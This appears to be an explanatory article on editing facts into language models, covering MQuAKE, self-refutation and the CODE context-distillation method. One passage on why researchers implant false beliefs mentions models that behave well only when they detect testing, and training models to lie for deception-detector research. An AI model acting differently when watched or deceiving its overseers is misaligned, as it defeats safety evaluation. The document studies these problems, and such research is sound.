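# Training language models on causal explanations of edited facts, and testing whether they reason with them

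## What would it mean for a model to reason with an edited fact?

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact that a language model has learned, without retraining the model from scratch. Facts go out of date when, for example, a country gets a new prime minister or a company moves its headquarters, and a model trained before the change keeps giving the old answer. Retraining a large model for every such change would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to replace facts one at a time.

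After an edit with many of the resulting methods, the model gives the new answer when asked about the fact directly, but often answers questions that depend on the fact as though nothing had changed. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed training the model using a causal narrative, a generated text that states the new fact and gives a cause for the change. Such training might teach the model to reason with the new fact, or only to recite a longer text.

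### Weights, fine-tuning and chain of thought

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The computation uses large matrices of numbers called weights, and the models in the experiments below have between six billion and seventy billion weights. A fact such as "cricket comes from England" shows up in the model's behaviour, as a high probability for "England" after a question about where cricket began. No single weight stores the fact the way a spreadsheet cell would.

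Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of chosen texts. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually come next and shifts the weights so that those tokens become likelier. Because adjusting every weight is expensive, many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

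W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At r = 8, the value Li and colleagues chose, B and A together have 65,536. Because the add-on changes the weights, the prompt doesn't need to include a reminder of the new fact.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Li and colleagues prompted models to write one by ending their test questions with "Let's think step by step." Researchers can inspect the steps, but these may not show how the model actually reached its answer. Writing the steps also changes the task, because each step becomes input for the next. A model that fails to combine two facts when it answers directly may succeed after writing the first one down.

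### Four things an edited model might do

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit as a change of object: (s, r, o → o′). One of the edits that Li and colleagues made will serve as the example throughout:

(cricket, country of origin, England → Australia)

The old answer is England and the new answer is Australia. This is a counterfactual edit, meaning that the new answer is false in the real world, and the explanation is invented too. After training, the model supports "Australia" by citing the discovery of colonial documents from the 1790s, which supposedly describe a fully formed game in Australia before anyone had codified it in England.

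Someone who claims that this model has "learned" the new fact could mean any of four things. Each calls for a different question.

| Achievement | A cricket question | An answer that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the new answer | Which country was cricket created in? | Australia |
| Repeating the explanation | Which country was cricket created in, and why? | Australia, because of the colonial documents from the 1790s |
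| Using the fact | What is the capital of the country where cricket was created? | Canberra |
| Using the explanation | Suppose a laboratory shows that the colonial cricket documents are forgeries from 1950. Where did cricket most likely begin? | Probably England after all |

A model trained only on the sentence "cricket was created in Australia" can learn to state the new answer, but its training gave it no explanation to repeat. When it has to elaborate, it may even deny its own answer and return to the original one, England.

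Repeating the explanation also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the fact. The words "Australia" and "1790s documents" both appear in the training text, so a model can learn by rote to produce them after "which country" and "why". "Canberra" may not appear there. To give it as the capital of the country where cricket originated, the model has to supply "Australia" itself, because the question doesn't mention it. Training on the explanation may leave the model's old path from cricket to England to London intact.

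Answering "Canberra" does not show that the model is using the documents, because any training that fixed "Australia" firmly enough would produce the same answer. The forgery question does test this. A model that has learned only "cricket comes from Australia" has no reason to change its mind when the old papers turn out to be fake, so it will answer wrongly. This question still needs a control, because a model that switches to England at any hint of doubt would pass by accident. A tester should therefore also ask about an irrelevant forgery, such as a fake map of Sydney harbour, and check that the answer stays Australia.

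### Multi-hop questions and the MQuAKE benchmark

Of the four, using the fact has been measured the longest, mostly with multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question requires a chain of two or more facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The question names only the first subject and asks for the last object.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard collection of multi-hop questions about edited facts. Its leading example is "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", which takes two hops, from the United Kingdom to its head of government, Boris Johnson, and from Johnson to his wife, Carrie Johnson. If an edit changes the head of government to Rishi Sunak, the right answer becomes Akshata Murty, although the edit never mentions her.

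To build the benchmark, Zhong and colleagues drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, could already recall one by one. A second language model then phrased each chain as a question in three different ways. The benchmark has two parts:

- MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual part, has 9,218 instances, of which the experiments use 3,000. For each edit, the builders drew a false object at random from those that occur with the same relation. One instance makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing.
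- MQuAKE-T, the temporal part, has 1,868 instances. Its edits are real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, mostly new holders of public offices.

Multi-hop accuracy is the share of these questions that a model answers correctly when the edited fact is one step in the chain. Zhong and colleagues counted an instance as correct if the model got at least one of the three phrasings right.

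The scores were still poor. ROME, a method that locates a fact in one layer of the network and rewrites weights there, got GPT-J to state 88.3% of the new answers in the counterfactual part. The edited model could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of instances, but its multi-hop accuracy was only 7.4%. Missing facts cannot explain a gap of that size. Neither can a general inability to chain facts, since GPT-J answered 40.5% of the same questions correctly before the edits, when the old answers still counted as right. On the temporal part, the edited model recalled 100% of the edits but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Chain of thought raised multi-hop accuracy to 19.9% on the counterfactual part and 11.3% on the temporal part, as one would expect if writing down the intermediate fact makes the questions easier to answer.

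GPT-J is weak by present standards, but the gap also appears in a stronger model. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on direct questions about counterfactual edits from MQuAKE. The model then answered every direct test question correctly but 23.7% of the multi-hop ones, or 27.1% with chain of thought.

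An edited fact can be at different places in a chain of reasoning. If the edit changes where cricket was created, it is the first hop in "What is the capital of the country where cricket was created?" It is the second hop in "Which country was Sachin Tendulkar's sport created in?", because the model must first get from Tendulkar to cricket. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two positions separately, with 240 and 359 questions, and reports accuracy separately for the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question. A single multi-hop score would not show which hop failed.

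Chains of triples also test a rather academic kind of inference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then asked the models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The false claim affects the budget only through several steps, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The answer can't be looked up in a database, so success on such tasks is better evidence of reasoning than naming the correct capital city.

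### What should stay the same

An edit can also change too much. Locality is the requirement that facts unrelated to the edit stay unchanged. After the cricket edit, the model should still say that a team has eleven players and that London is the capital of England. Gao and colleagues measured locality with questions about neighbouring facts. On these, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with the perfect score on direct questions fell from 96.5% to 52.7%.

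It can be hard to tell which facts are unrelated to an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effect" for the set of other facts that must change for the edit to hold. This set can be small or very large. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes who his siblings' siblings are but not who his mother is. Moving Rome from Italy to France changes the location of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts.

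The triple alone often doesn't determine which other facts should change. If cricket began in Australia, someone must have carried it to England, but the triple doesn't specify who or when. It also leaves open whether history itself changed or only historians' opinion of it. Slocum and colleagues had the same problem with a false inverse-cube law of gravity, which left open whether the length of the year changes or something else preserves it. They dealt with it by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the false claim is true. A causal narrative can similarly fill in details for the cricket edit. The 1790s documents imply that cricket was Australian all along and that earlier historians were wrong, so the answer to a question about what people in 1900 thought should still be "England". This is a reason to expect explanations to help even if they don't make the new answer more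 persuasive.

### Internalisation

A fact is internalised when the model's weights hold it and the model uses it in inferences that need it, with no reminder in the prompt. This definition excludes reminders because using a fact from the prompt is easier than using one held only in the weights. Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, a system that leaves the weights unchanged, keeps the edits in an external list, splits each question into sub-questions and looks up the relevant edit for each. With GPT-J, it reached 38.9% on the counterfactual part and 85.9% on the temporal part when it handled one instance at a time. So even this small model can often use a new fact in its prompt, at least when the system also breaks up the question.

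Reminding a model of a fact in the prompt also affects how it treats that fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false claims into the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B. The model sometimes went along with the claims but almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers scored every response that cited the prompt as a failure, even if the citation was in the chain of thought, because a model that writes "the provided facts say" is following an instruction rather than treating the claim as its own knowledge.

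### Why anyone edits in false facts

Researchers teach models false facts, such as that cricket is Australian, rather than true updates mainly for experimental control. If a model gives the right answer after a true update, it may have known that answer beforehand. Li and colleagues ran the two-hop questions of MQuAKE-T on Qwen-2.5-7B before making any edit, and it already gave the "new" answer to 60.8% of them, presumably because its training data included the recent events. On MQuAKE's counterfactual part the figure was 1.5%, so whatever an edited model scores above that is very probably due to the edit.

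The drawback of this control is that random substitution produces absurd claims, such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", an example from Gao and colleagues. A method that fails on such an edit might still work on a plausible one, such as a new chief executive. To avoid this problem, Gao and colleagues wrote FictBio, a set of realistic changes of office in which the new office-holders are fictional people. The cricket edit falls between the two, because it is well documented as false but not absurd.

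A model that can state an edited fact but doesn't use it is a practical problem for anyone who wants to keep a deployed model current. For example, it might name the new prime minister correctly but name the predecessor's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to. Such a model is arguably worse than one that is consistently out of date, because a user who checks it with a direct question will think it is up to date.

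AI safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, suggest making a model believe that it isn't being evaluated, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Researchers also implant beliefs to build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately induced flaw for others to study, and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. All of these uses fail if the model only recites the belief without reasoning with it. If a model says no one is monitoring it but plans its actions as if someone were, a safety test will look more reassuring than it should.

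The same problem affects research on lie detectors for AI, where an experimenter might train a model to hold a false belief and then to lie about it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such training does not by itself guarantee that the model holds the belief. Researchers have to check for it, using much the same methods as for any other belief a model might have. "Belief" in this literature is mostly shorthand. Sutradhar and Roger define it as behaving as if the fact were true, so the central question is which behaviour to test.

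## Why do models contradict facts that were edited in without an explanation?

A model can contradict an edited fact within a single response. Li and colleagues used a fine-tuning method called AdaLoRA to change cricket's country of origin from England to Australia in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then asked the model which country cricket was created in, without mentioning England. The model began its response with "Cricket was created in Australia." In the next sentence, it wrote that the game "was actually created in England". It then gave a numbered list of points about cricket's English origins and concluded that "cricket was created in England, not Australia."

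Li and colleagues call this "epistemic dissonance". It also happens with true updates. After an edit that made Humza Yousaf the head of the Scottish government, the model answered Yousaf, then wrote that he did not hold the title and switched to his predecessor, Nicola Sturgeon. The model does not always go back to the old answer. After an edit that credited U2's album *The Unforgettable Fire* to ABBA, the model answered ABBA, labeled that answer incorrect, and then recommended "The Final Countdown" instead.

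### The self-refutation rate

The self-refutation rate is the share of edits, among those where the model first gives the new answer, in which it then denies that answer and does not return to it. A judge model, meaning a second language model that grades the first one's responses, reads each response and flags it if all of these hold:

- The model asserts the new answer as true.
- It then explicitly denies the new answer, with words such as "incorrect" or "is not".
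- Its final answer is something other than the new answer.

A response that mentions Australia only to explain why it is wrong doesn't count, because the model never asserted it. Wavering doesn't count either if the model settles on Australia in the end, and neither does endless repetition without a denial. The ABBA response does count, since the final answer need not be the old one. (All of this depends on the judge reading the responses correctly.)

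Li and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. A direct query is a single-hop question with the usual request to think step by step. In an adversarial probe, the model must choose between the old and new answers, labelled A and B, and also discuss the subject. For cricket, the options are England and Australia, and the model has to describe cricket before or after choosing. The researchers varied the order of the options and of the instructions. They designed the probe to bring up whatever else the model knows about cricket, and describe it as a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary use.

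The rate is then a simple fraction:

self-refutation rate = (edits with at least one flagged response) / (edits whose new answer the model asserts under direct queries)

The headline figures count an edit as self-refuting if even one response to either kind of prompt is self-refuting, so the rate tends to rise with the number of prompts. For example, if each response had an independent 8% chance of self-refutation and each edit got five responses, about 34% of edits (1 − 0.92⁵) would count as self-refuting. A rate of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a user would see a contradiction in a third of conversations.

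Restricting the denominator to successful edits prevents a method that hardly ever changes the model's answer from looking very consistent. However, it also means that each method's rate is calculated on its own set of edits. If a method succeeds only on easy edits, its rate describes only those.

### How the methods edit, and how often the models refute themselves

AdaLoRA is a variant of the low-rank fine-tuning described above that gives more of its small parameter budget to the weight matrices where it helps most. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET belong to a different family, known as locate-then-edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the objective that most of this family shares roughly as follows:

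minimise over Δ: Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖

W is a weight matrix in a chosen layer and Δ is the change to it. For the cricket edit, k is the vector that the model computes at the word "cricket" just before that layer. The method first searches for a vector m that, if the layer produced it, would make the model output "Australia". It then solves for a Δ such that W + Δ maps k to m. The second sum, weighted by λ, runs over other facts and keeps their outputs unchanged.

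The three methods differ in how they make the change:

- MEMIT spreads it over several layers and can handle many facts at once.
- AlphaEdit restricts it to directions that leave the outputs for a sample of preserved facts untouched.
- EMMET edits facts in batches and requires each k to map to its m exactly, not just approximately.

The table gives the combined self-refutation rates for edits drawn from MQuAKE's two-hop chains. The questions behind the rates are all single-hop.

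| Method | Counterfactual edits, Llama-3.1-8B | Counterfactual edits, Qwen-2.5-7B | Real updates, Llama-3.1-8B | Real updates, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 29.2% | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| MEMIT | 24.2% | 29.4% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 30.8% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
| EMMET | 22.9% | 25.9% | 4.2% | 17.3% |

Self-refutation rates were higher for counterfactual edits drawn from four-hop chains, between 33.5% and 57.6%. Direct queries alone produced much less self-refutation, between 4.1% and 29.3% on Llama depending on the method, so the adversarial probes account for a good part of the totals.

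Small differences in the table probably mean little. The example runs in *CODE*, the software Li and colleagues released with their paper, use up to 400 test cases. A rate of 30% measured on 300 edits would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The gaps between MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET on counterfactual edits fall within that margin.

Most of the rates are lower for real updates. Both models had already learned many of these updates in training, so this is what one would expect if the problem comes from the model's existing knowledge. AlphaEdit on Qwen is the exception, at about 30% in both cases. AlphaEdit also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the single facts in the real-update chains from 73.5% to 54.7%. Existing knowledge can't easily explain why an edit would make a model worse at facts it mostly knew, so it seems more likely that the edit damaged the model.

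### What goes wrong after the answer

The locate-then-edit objective applies only at the point where the model should produce "Australia", not to the sentences that follow, in which the model draws on everything else it has learned about cricket.

The usual tests of editing don't check what the model writes after the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier evaluations used "teacher forcing", feeding the model the correct answer token by token and checking its prediction at each step. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so a model that outputs "Australia" and then contradicts it would pass.

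Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on questions that the models had originally answered wrongly, so the edits were corrections. On Llama-2-7B, the average success rate was 38.5% under realistic question answering, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Two methods lowered the realistic average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%, but MEMIT still scored only 55.2%.

In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, much of the loss came from letting the model write past the length of the correct answer. MEMIT's success rate was 88.6% when the researchers cut responses off at that length, and 46.1% when they let the model stop by itself. ROME, the single-layer method that MEMIT extends, fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of the extra text was false, such as the claim that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", but some was only repetition or irrelevant detail. These figures are evidence that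 an edit controls little beyond the answer itself, but they don't measure how often the old fact comes back.

### Forcing the new answer on an unedited model

An edited model might contradict itself because the edit damaged its weights, or because the new fact doesn't fit with the rest of what it learned. Li and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by making an unedited model begin its response with "The answer is [new answer]" and letting it continue. They used the same questions and probes as before.

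The model still contradicted the forced answer when its weights were undamaged, at a rate that reached 95.6% on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, the forced opening named James Henry Breasted, an Egyptologist, as the founder of Singularity University. The model then wrote that this was "not entirely accurate", explained who Breasted was, and named the real founders, Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil.

The researchers then repeated the test with a causal narrative in the prompt, and Qwen's rate fell to 6.6%. Adding narratives to the edited models' prompts also brought their rates close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that self-refutation is an inherent flaw of writing isolated facts into a model, and that better editing algorithms can therefore help only a little.

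This conclusion is too strong. An unedited model still holds the old fact, so if it is forced to say that an Egyptologist founded Singularity University, it should correct the error. The experiment shows that a model can produce an answer without having learned it, and can contradict itself without damage to its weights. It doesn't show that every edit to the weights must leave the model in the same position as one with a forced opening.

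Li and colleagues' results suggest that editing a model differs from forcing it to give an answer. With counterfactual edits from two-hop chains, Qwen refuted itself in 26% to 31% of cases after the four kinds of edit, compared with up to 95.6% when it was unedited and forced to answer. If editing only forced out an answer, the rates should be similar. Part of the gap may arise because the rates after editing exclude failed edits, whereas a forced answer never fails, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

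The fall to 6.6% is also weaker evidence for causal explanations than it appears. The narrative was in the prompt, where even small models can use new facts fairly well, and besides giving a cause, it stated explicitly that the old answer was wrong.

A more informative version of the experiment would force the *old* answer on an *edited* model. If the model had really learned that cricket is Australian, it should correct itself to Australia after being forced to begin with "The answer is England".

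### Does the old fact survive an edit?

Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that an unedited model is a poor stand-in for an edited one because nothing has erased its old fact. They reply in an appendix that ordinary edits don't really erase the old fact either. Citing Liu and colleagues, they argue that such edits exploit shortcuts and leave the model's underlying understanding unchanged. Whether this reply works depends on what ordinary edits do to the old fact. Li and colleagues also concede that the forced-answer test does not definitively invalidate all methods that edit weights, which is a more modest claim than the one in the body of their paper.

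Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods with negated questions. They used MEMIT to edit a standard set of counterfactuals into Llama-3-8B, such as that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The edited model completed sentences like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with the new answer in 98.2% of cases, but it also gave that answer in 69.4% of cases when the sentence ended in "is not". When they instead edited in negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is *not* English, and asked what the language *is*, the model gave the excluded answer in 81.5% of cases. The edit seems to have linked the name to the word "English" largely regardless of the words in between.

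The negation test doesn't include an unedited model for comparison, though, and small models may handle "is not" badly even without an edit. The failure is also less universal than Liu and colleagues suggest, since MEMIT's rate after "is not" was only 6.2% on another of their four datasets.

Their true-or-false test is more convincing. They asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and left out cases where the model had answered "true" both before and after the edit. After MEMIT edits, Llama gave the new answer in 98.2% of cases when completing the sentence, but accepted only 64.6% of the edits as true. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. However, each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and Yang and colleagues found that long runs of edits can ruin a model, so some of these failures may come from accumulated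 damage.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the old fact survives. They trained a single "mask", which sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero, to undo thousands of different edits made with ROME and MEMIT. They then applied it to edits that it had not been trained on.

The mask typically removed about 5% to 15% of the layer's weights. Across three models, it made the old answer more likely than the new one again in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. Without the mask, the old answer was more likely in at most 7.2%. The mask had no information about those facts, so the old answers must have still been in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits write an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact.

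This supports Li and colleagues' reply, at least for ROME and MEMIT. An edited model can apparently hold both the old fact and something that suppresses it. Holding the old fact makes it similar to an unedited model in an important way, but the suppression is a real difference and may be why edited models refute themselves much less often than the forced unedited model.

Suppression can also fail when the prompt points to the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, placed one of three reminders before the test question: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B went back to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 52.8% after MEMIT, although both methods had scored 100% on the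 ordinary test of the new answer.

Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already reverted to the old answer, so these percentages don't estimate how often edits fail in general. They do show that reversion happens, and that it also affects methods not used to select the cases, such as AlphaEdit.

Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to write. Switching off the most relevant heads in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16.5% to 20.7%. They take this as evidence that the heads hold the original knowledge. But the reminders often contain the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it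 from the prompt.

### Contradiction in models that reason at length

A model that writes out more of its reasoning has more opportunities to detect a conflict. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on new answers alone, it sometimes recalled an edited fact correctly and then rejected it. In one case, it recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, described this as "fictional", and went back to the answer it had learned before the edit. It did much the same with an edit that made Swedish the official language of Japan. Both edits are absurd, but the failure is the same one Li and colleagues found in much smaller models.

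*EtCon* (2025) also reports a mismatch between what an edit stores and what the model then generates. It attributes this to the lack of a second training stage to consolidate the new fact in the model's free-running output.

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models that reason about images. In one example, the picture shows the central library of Mexico's national university, and the edit identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model recognised the real building and rejected the edit. The clearest cases came from a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. With that method, the model Vision-R1 gave the new answer and based its reasoning on it in 57.2% of cases when the image was compatible with the edit, but in 10.8% when the image contradicted it. Both figures are for a different photo of the same subject.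 So a model can reject a bare assertion, even one in the prompt, if it has strong enough evidence against it.

Changing a model's weights can implant a fact deeply. Slocum and colleagues found that locate-then-edit methods failed to do this, but that synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all present a claim as true, often succeeded. Even then, claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle. Both methods change the weights, but synthetic document finetuning gives the model far more to learn from than a single sentence, such as the one about cricket and Australia.

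## How is a model trained on a causal explanation?

Three procedures for training a model on an explained fact have been tried extensively, and all of them start with a language model writing a text that presents the new fact as true. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the edited model to predict that text token by token. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, and Gao and colleagues' method instead have a copy of the unedited model answer questions with the text in its prompt, then train the edited model to respond in the same way without the text.

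Researchers call the copy the teacher and the model being trained the student. Training the student to match the teacher is called distillation. Here both start from the same weights and the teacher's only advantage is the text in its prompt, so the training is called context distillation.

### CODE: writing and checking the article

CODE stands for Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing. For each edit, the pipeline collects the descriptions and main properties of the subject and the new answer from Wikidata, so that the news article it generates describes the right people and things. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, then writes the article. It is prompted to invent a plausible cause for the update, to leave the new answer as the only true one, and to introduce the subject unambiguously.

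In the article that attributes U2's album *The Unforgettable Fire* to ABBA, for example, an archivist cataloguing the estate of ABBA's sound engineer finds the original master tapes, with ABBA's vocal harmonies on them. According to the article, everyone wrongly credited U2 because the band had re-recorded the material with its own singer and the origin of the songs was lost.

A judge model then checks each article on four points:

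- It establishes the new answer as the only current fact.
- It describes the old answer as incorrect or outdated.
- It explains the change with a logical cause.
- It leaves no ambiguity between the old and new answers.

If an article fails any check, the generator writes another until one passes. The judge has to accept the new answer as true even though it contradicts real-world facts, since it would otherwise reject every counterfactual article. As a result, it can check whether an article gives a cause but can hardly check whether the cause is believable. Li and colleagues say the fourth check also screens out hallucinated entities, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. The article about the word "halfback" cites a directive from an "International Football History Museum" and quotes a "Dr. Elara Voss", and both appear to be invented.

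The causal narratives in these articles use two kinds of cause. Humza Yousaf became head of the Scottish government because Nicola Sturgeon resigned and her party elected a successor, so that explanation gives a cause of the fact itself. The colonial documents are evidence that cricket began in Australia, so they cause a change in the accepted answer rather than the fact itself. A test of whether the model uses the explanation has to fit the type. The tester can suppose that the documents are forgeries in the cricket case, but would have to suppose that the resignation or the election never took place in Yousaf's.

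For real updates, Li and colleagues suggest skipping the generator and using actual news reports, which usually explain a change anyway.

### CODE: selecting a reasoning trace

With the article in its prompt, the teacher receives a direct, single-hop question about the fact and writes several candidate reasoning traces. CODE keeps the trace with the highest score:

score(z) = (1/n) · Σⱼ log p₀(o′ⱼ | q, z, o′₁ … o′ⱼ₋₁)

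Here q is the question, z is a trace, and o′₁ to o′ₙ are the tokens of the new answer. p₀ is the probability that the unedited model assigns to a token given everything to the right of the bar. The score is the average log-probability of the new answer's tokens, given the question and the trace.

Suppose the new answer has two tokens. After one trace, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, so the score is (ln 0.6 + ln 0.9)/2 ≈ −0.31. After another trace, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is about −0.92. CODE keeps the trace that scored −0.31, because a score closer to zero means a likelier answer. (Dividing by n makes no difference to this choice, since all the traces for one edit lead to the same answer.)

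The prompt does not include the article when the model computes these scores, so a trace must make "Australia" likely through its own content. A trace that recounts the documents from the 1790s might well do so. Li and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how well a trace connects the old state of affairs to the new one.

But a trace that merely states "Cricket was created in Australia" could score just as well, because the model then only has to repeat a word from the trace. The score measures how predictable a trace makes the answer, whether or not the trace explains it. Many of the winning traces probably contain some of the explanation, because the teacher could draw on the article, but selecting by score doesn't ensure it. Deleting "Australia" from each trace before scoring would be a stricter test.

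The student then trains on the winning trace followed by the new answer. Calling this combined text y and the student's probabilities pₛ, the loss for one example is:

loss₁ = −Σₜ log pₛ(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The article is no longer included, so the student learns to produce the trace from the question alone.

### CODE: correcting the student's own text

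Fine-tuning on a fixed text has a known weakness called exposure bias. The student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. When it writes its own text, it may produce a word that the teacher would not have chosen, and it has not been trained to continue from there. An edited model that has just written "Cricket was created in Australia. However," has this problem.

CODE's second stage is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities serve to correct it. For each training example, the student writes nine responses of up to 180 tokens. At every position in a response, the procedure compares two distributions over the next token. One is the student's, given the question and the response so far. The other is the teacher's, given the same question and the same response so far, but also the article N. The loss adds up the differences:

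loss₂ = average over student responses y of Σₜ KL( p₀(· | q, N, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ pₛ(· | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q over tokens v, it is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

Suppose the student has written "Cricket was created in" and only two continuations matter. The teacher gives "Australia" a probability of 0.9 and "England" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at this position is

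0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.23. It reaches zero when the two distributions match.

The same comparison happens at every later token. If the student has written "Cricket was created in Australia." and then gives "However" a high probability, the teacher, with the article in its prompt, will probably give it a low one, so the loss will be large where the self-refutation starts. Locate-then-edit methods don't make this comparison, because their objective doesn't cover the tokens after the answer.

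CODE trains the student to match a teacher whose weights stay frozen, so any mistakes the teacher makes even with the article in its prompt become part of the student's target. The teacher also continues from the student's text, even when the student has gone wrong. If the student has already written three sentences about village greens in Sussex, even the teacher may give a high probability to "England" as the next word.

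Li and colleagues argue that on-policy training is unstable when student and teacher start too far apart, and that it works best when many of their most likely next tokens already match. This is one reason to do the fixed-text stage first, since training on the selected trace moves the student close enough to the teacher for the corrections to be useful.

Comparing the full distributions would take a lot of memory, since these models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. CODE therefore compares the distributions only over the teacher's 24 most likely tokens and the student's 24 most likely tokens. Li and colleagues measured the divergence from the teacher to the student, as in the formula above, but got similar results with the opposite direction.

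A single edit takes 20 training steps with a batch size of 36, or 720 student responses if the batch size counts responses. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, took 569 seconds for one edit and 55 seconds per edit when 90 edits were trained in one run.

In the standard version of CODE, every training question is single-hop. For example, the student is trained to answer where cricket was created, and may give the reason in its answer, but it is not trained to name the capital of the country where cricket was created. Li and colleagues also built an augmented version that adds multi-hop training data, to compare CODE fairly with CaKE, an editing method that relies on such data.

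### Training on questions that need the fact

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model learns to use a fact by practising on problems it can't solve without that fact, so nearly all of their training material is multi-hop questions.

The explanation is shorter than in CODE. For each fact, Gemini 3 writes one background story as a news item, with a publication, a date, a headline and a few sentences of text. For counterfactual edits, it is prompted to invent specific details that prove the fact. One story, similar to the cricket example, moves the invention of baseball to Japan. In it, archaeologists discover rulebooks from 1630 for a game called "Yakyu", which Dutch traders had carried to America. For the realistic changes of office in FictBio, the story reports an election or an appointment. Gemini also writes a short biography of the fictional office-holder, mentioning real universities,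 employers and towns that the questions can build on.

The unedited model then writes questions that combine the new fact with related older facts it recalls, which Gao and colleagues call anchor facts. If the new fact is that the fictional Robert Sterling is chief executive of McDonald's, and the anchor fact is the company's slogan, a question might be about the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads. For an edit that makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, one question is about the currency of the country where the 1964 Nobel Peace Prize winner is a citizen. The new fact may also be the last step in the reasoning, as in a question about who leads the country where Stonehenge is.

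Another prompt filters out questions that a model could answer without the new fact. This leaves 25 to 55 training questions per fact, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues checked 200 of the questions for MQuAKE's counterfactual edits by hand and found problems in 20. Twelve were redundant, four needed only one hop, and four revealed the answer.

The teacher answers each question two or three times. Its prompt contains the story, followed by a notice that the news supersedes everything it previously knew about the subject. The student then trains to match the teacher's distribution along these responses:

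loss = KL( p₀(r | story, q) ‖ pₛ(r | q) )

This is the same divergence as in CODE's second stage, and the cricket calculation would come out the same, but here the teacher writes the response r instead of the student. The student therefore gets no corrections on its own sentences, and exposure bias remains a possible problem. Matching a whole distribution does give the student more information than loss₁, because it learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative as well as which token came next.

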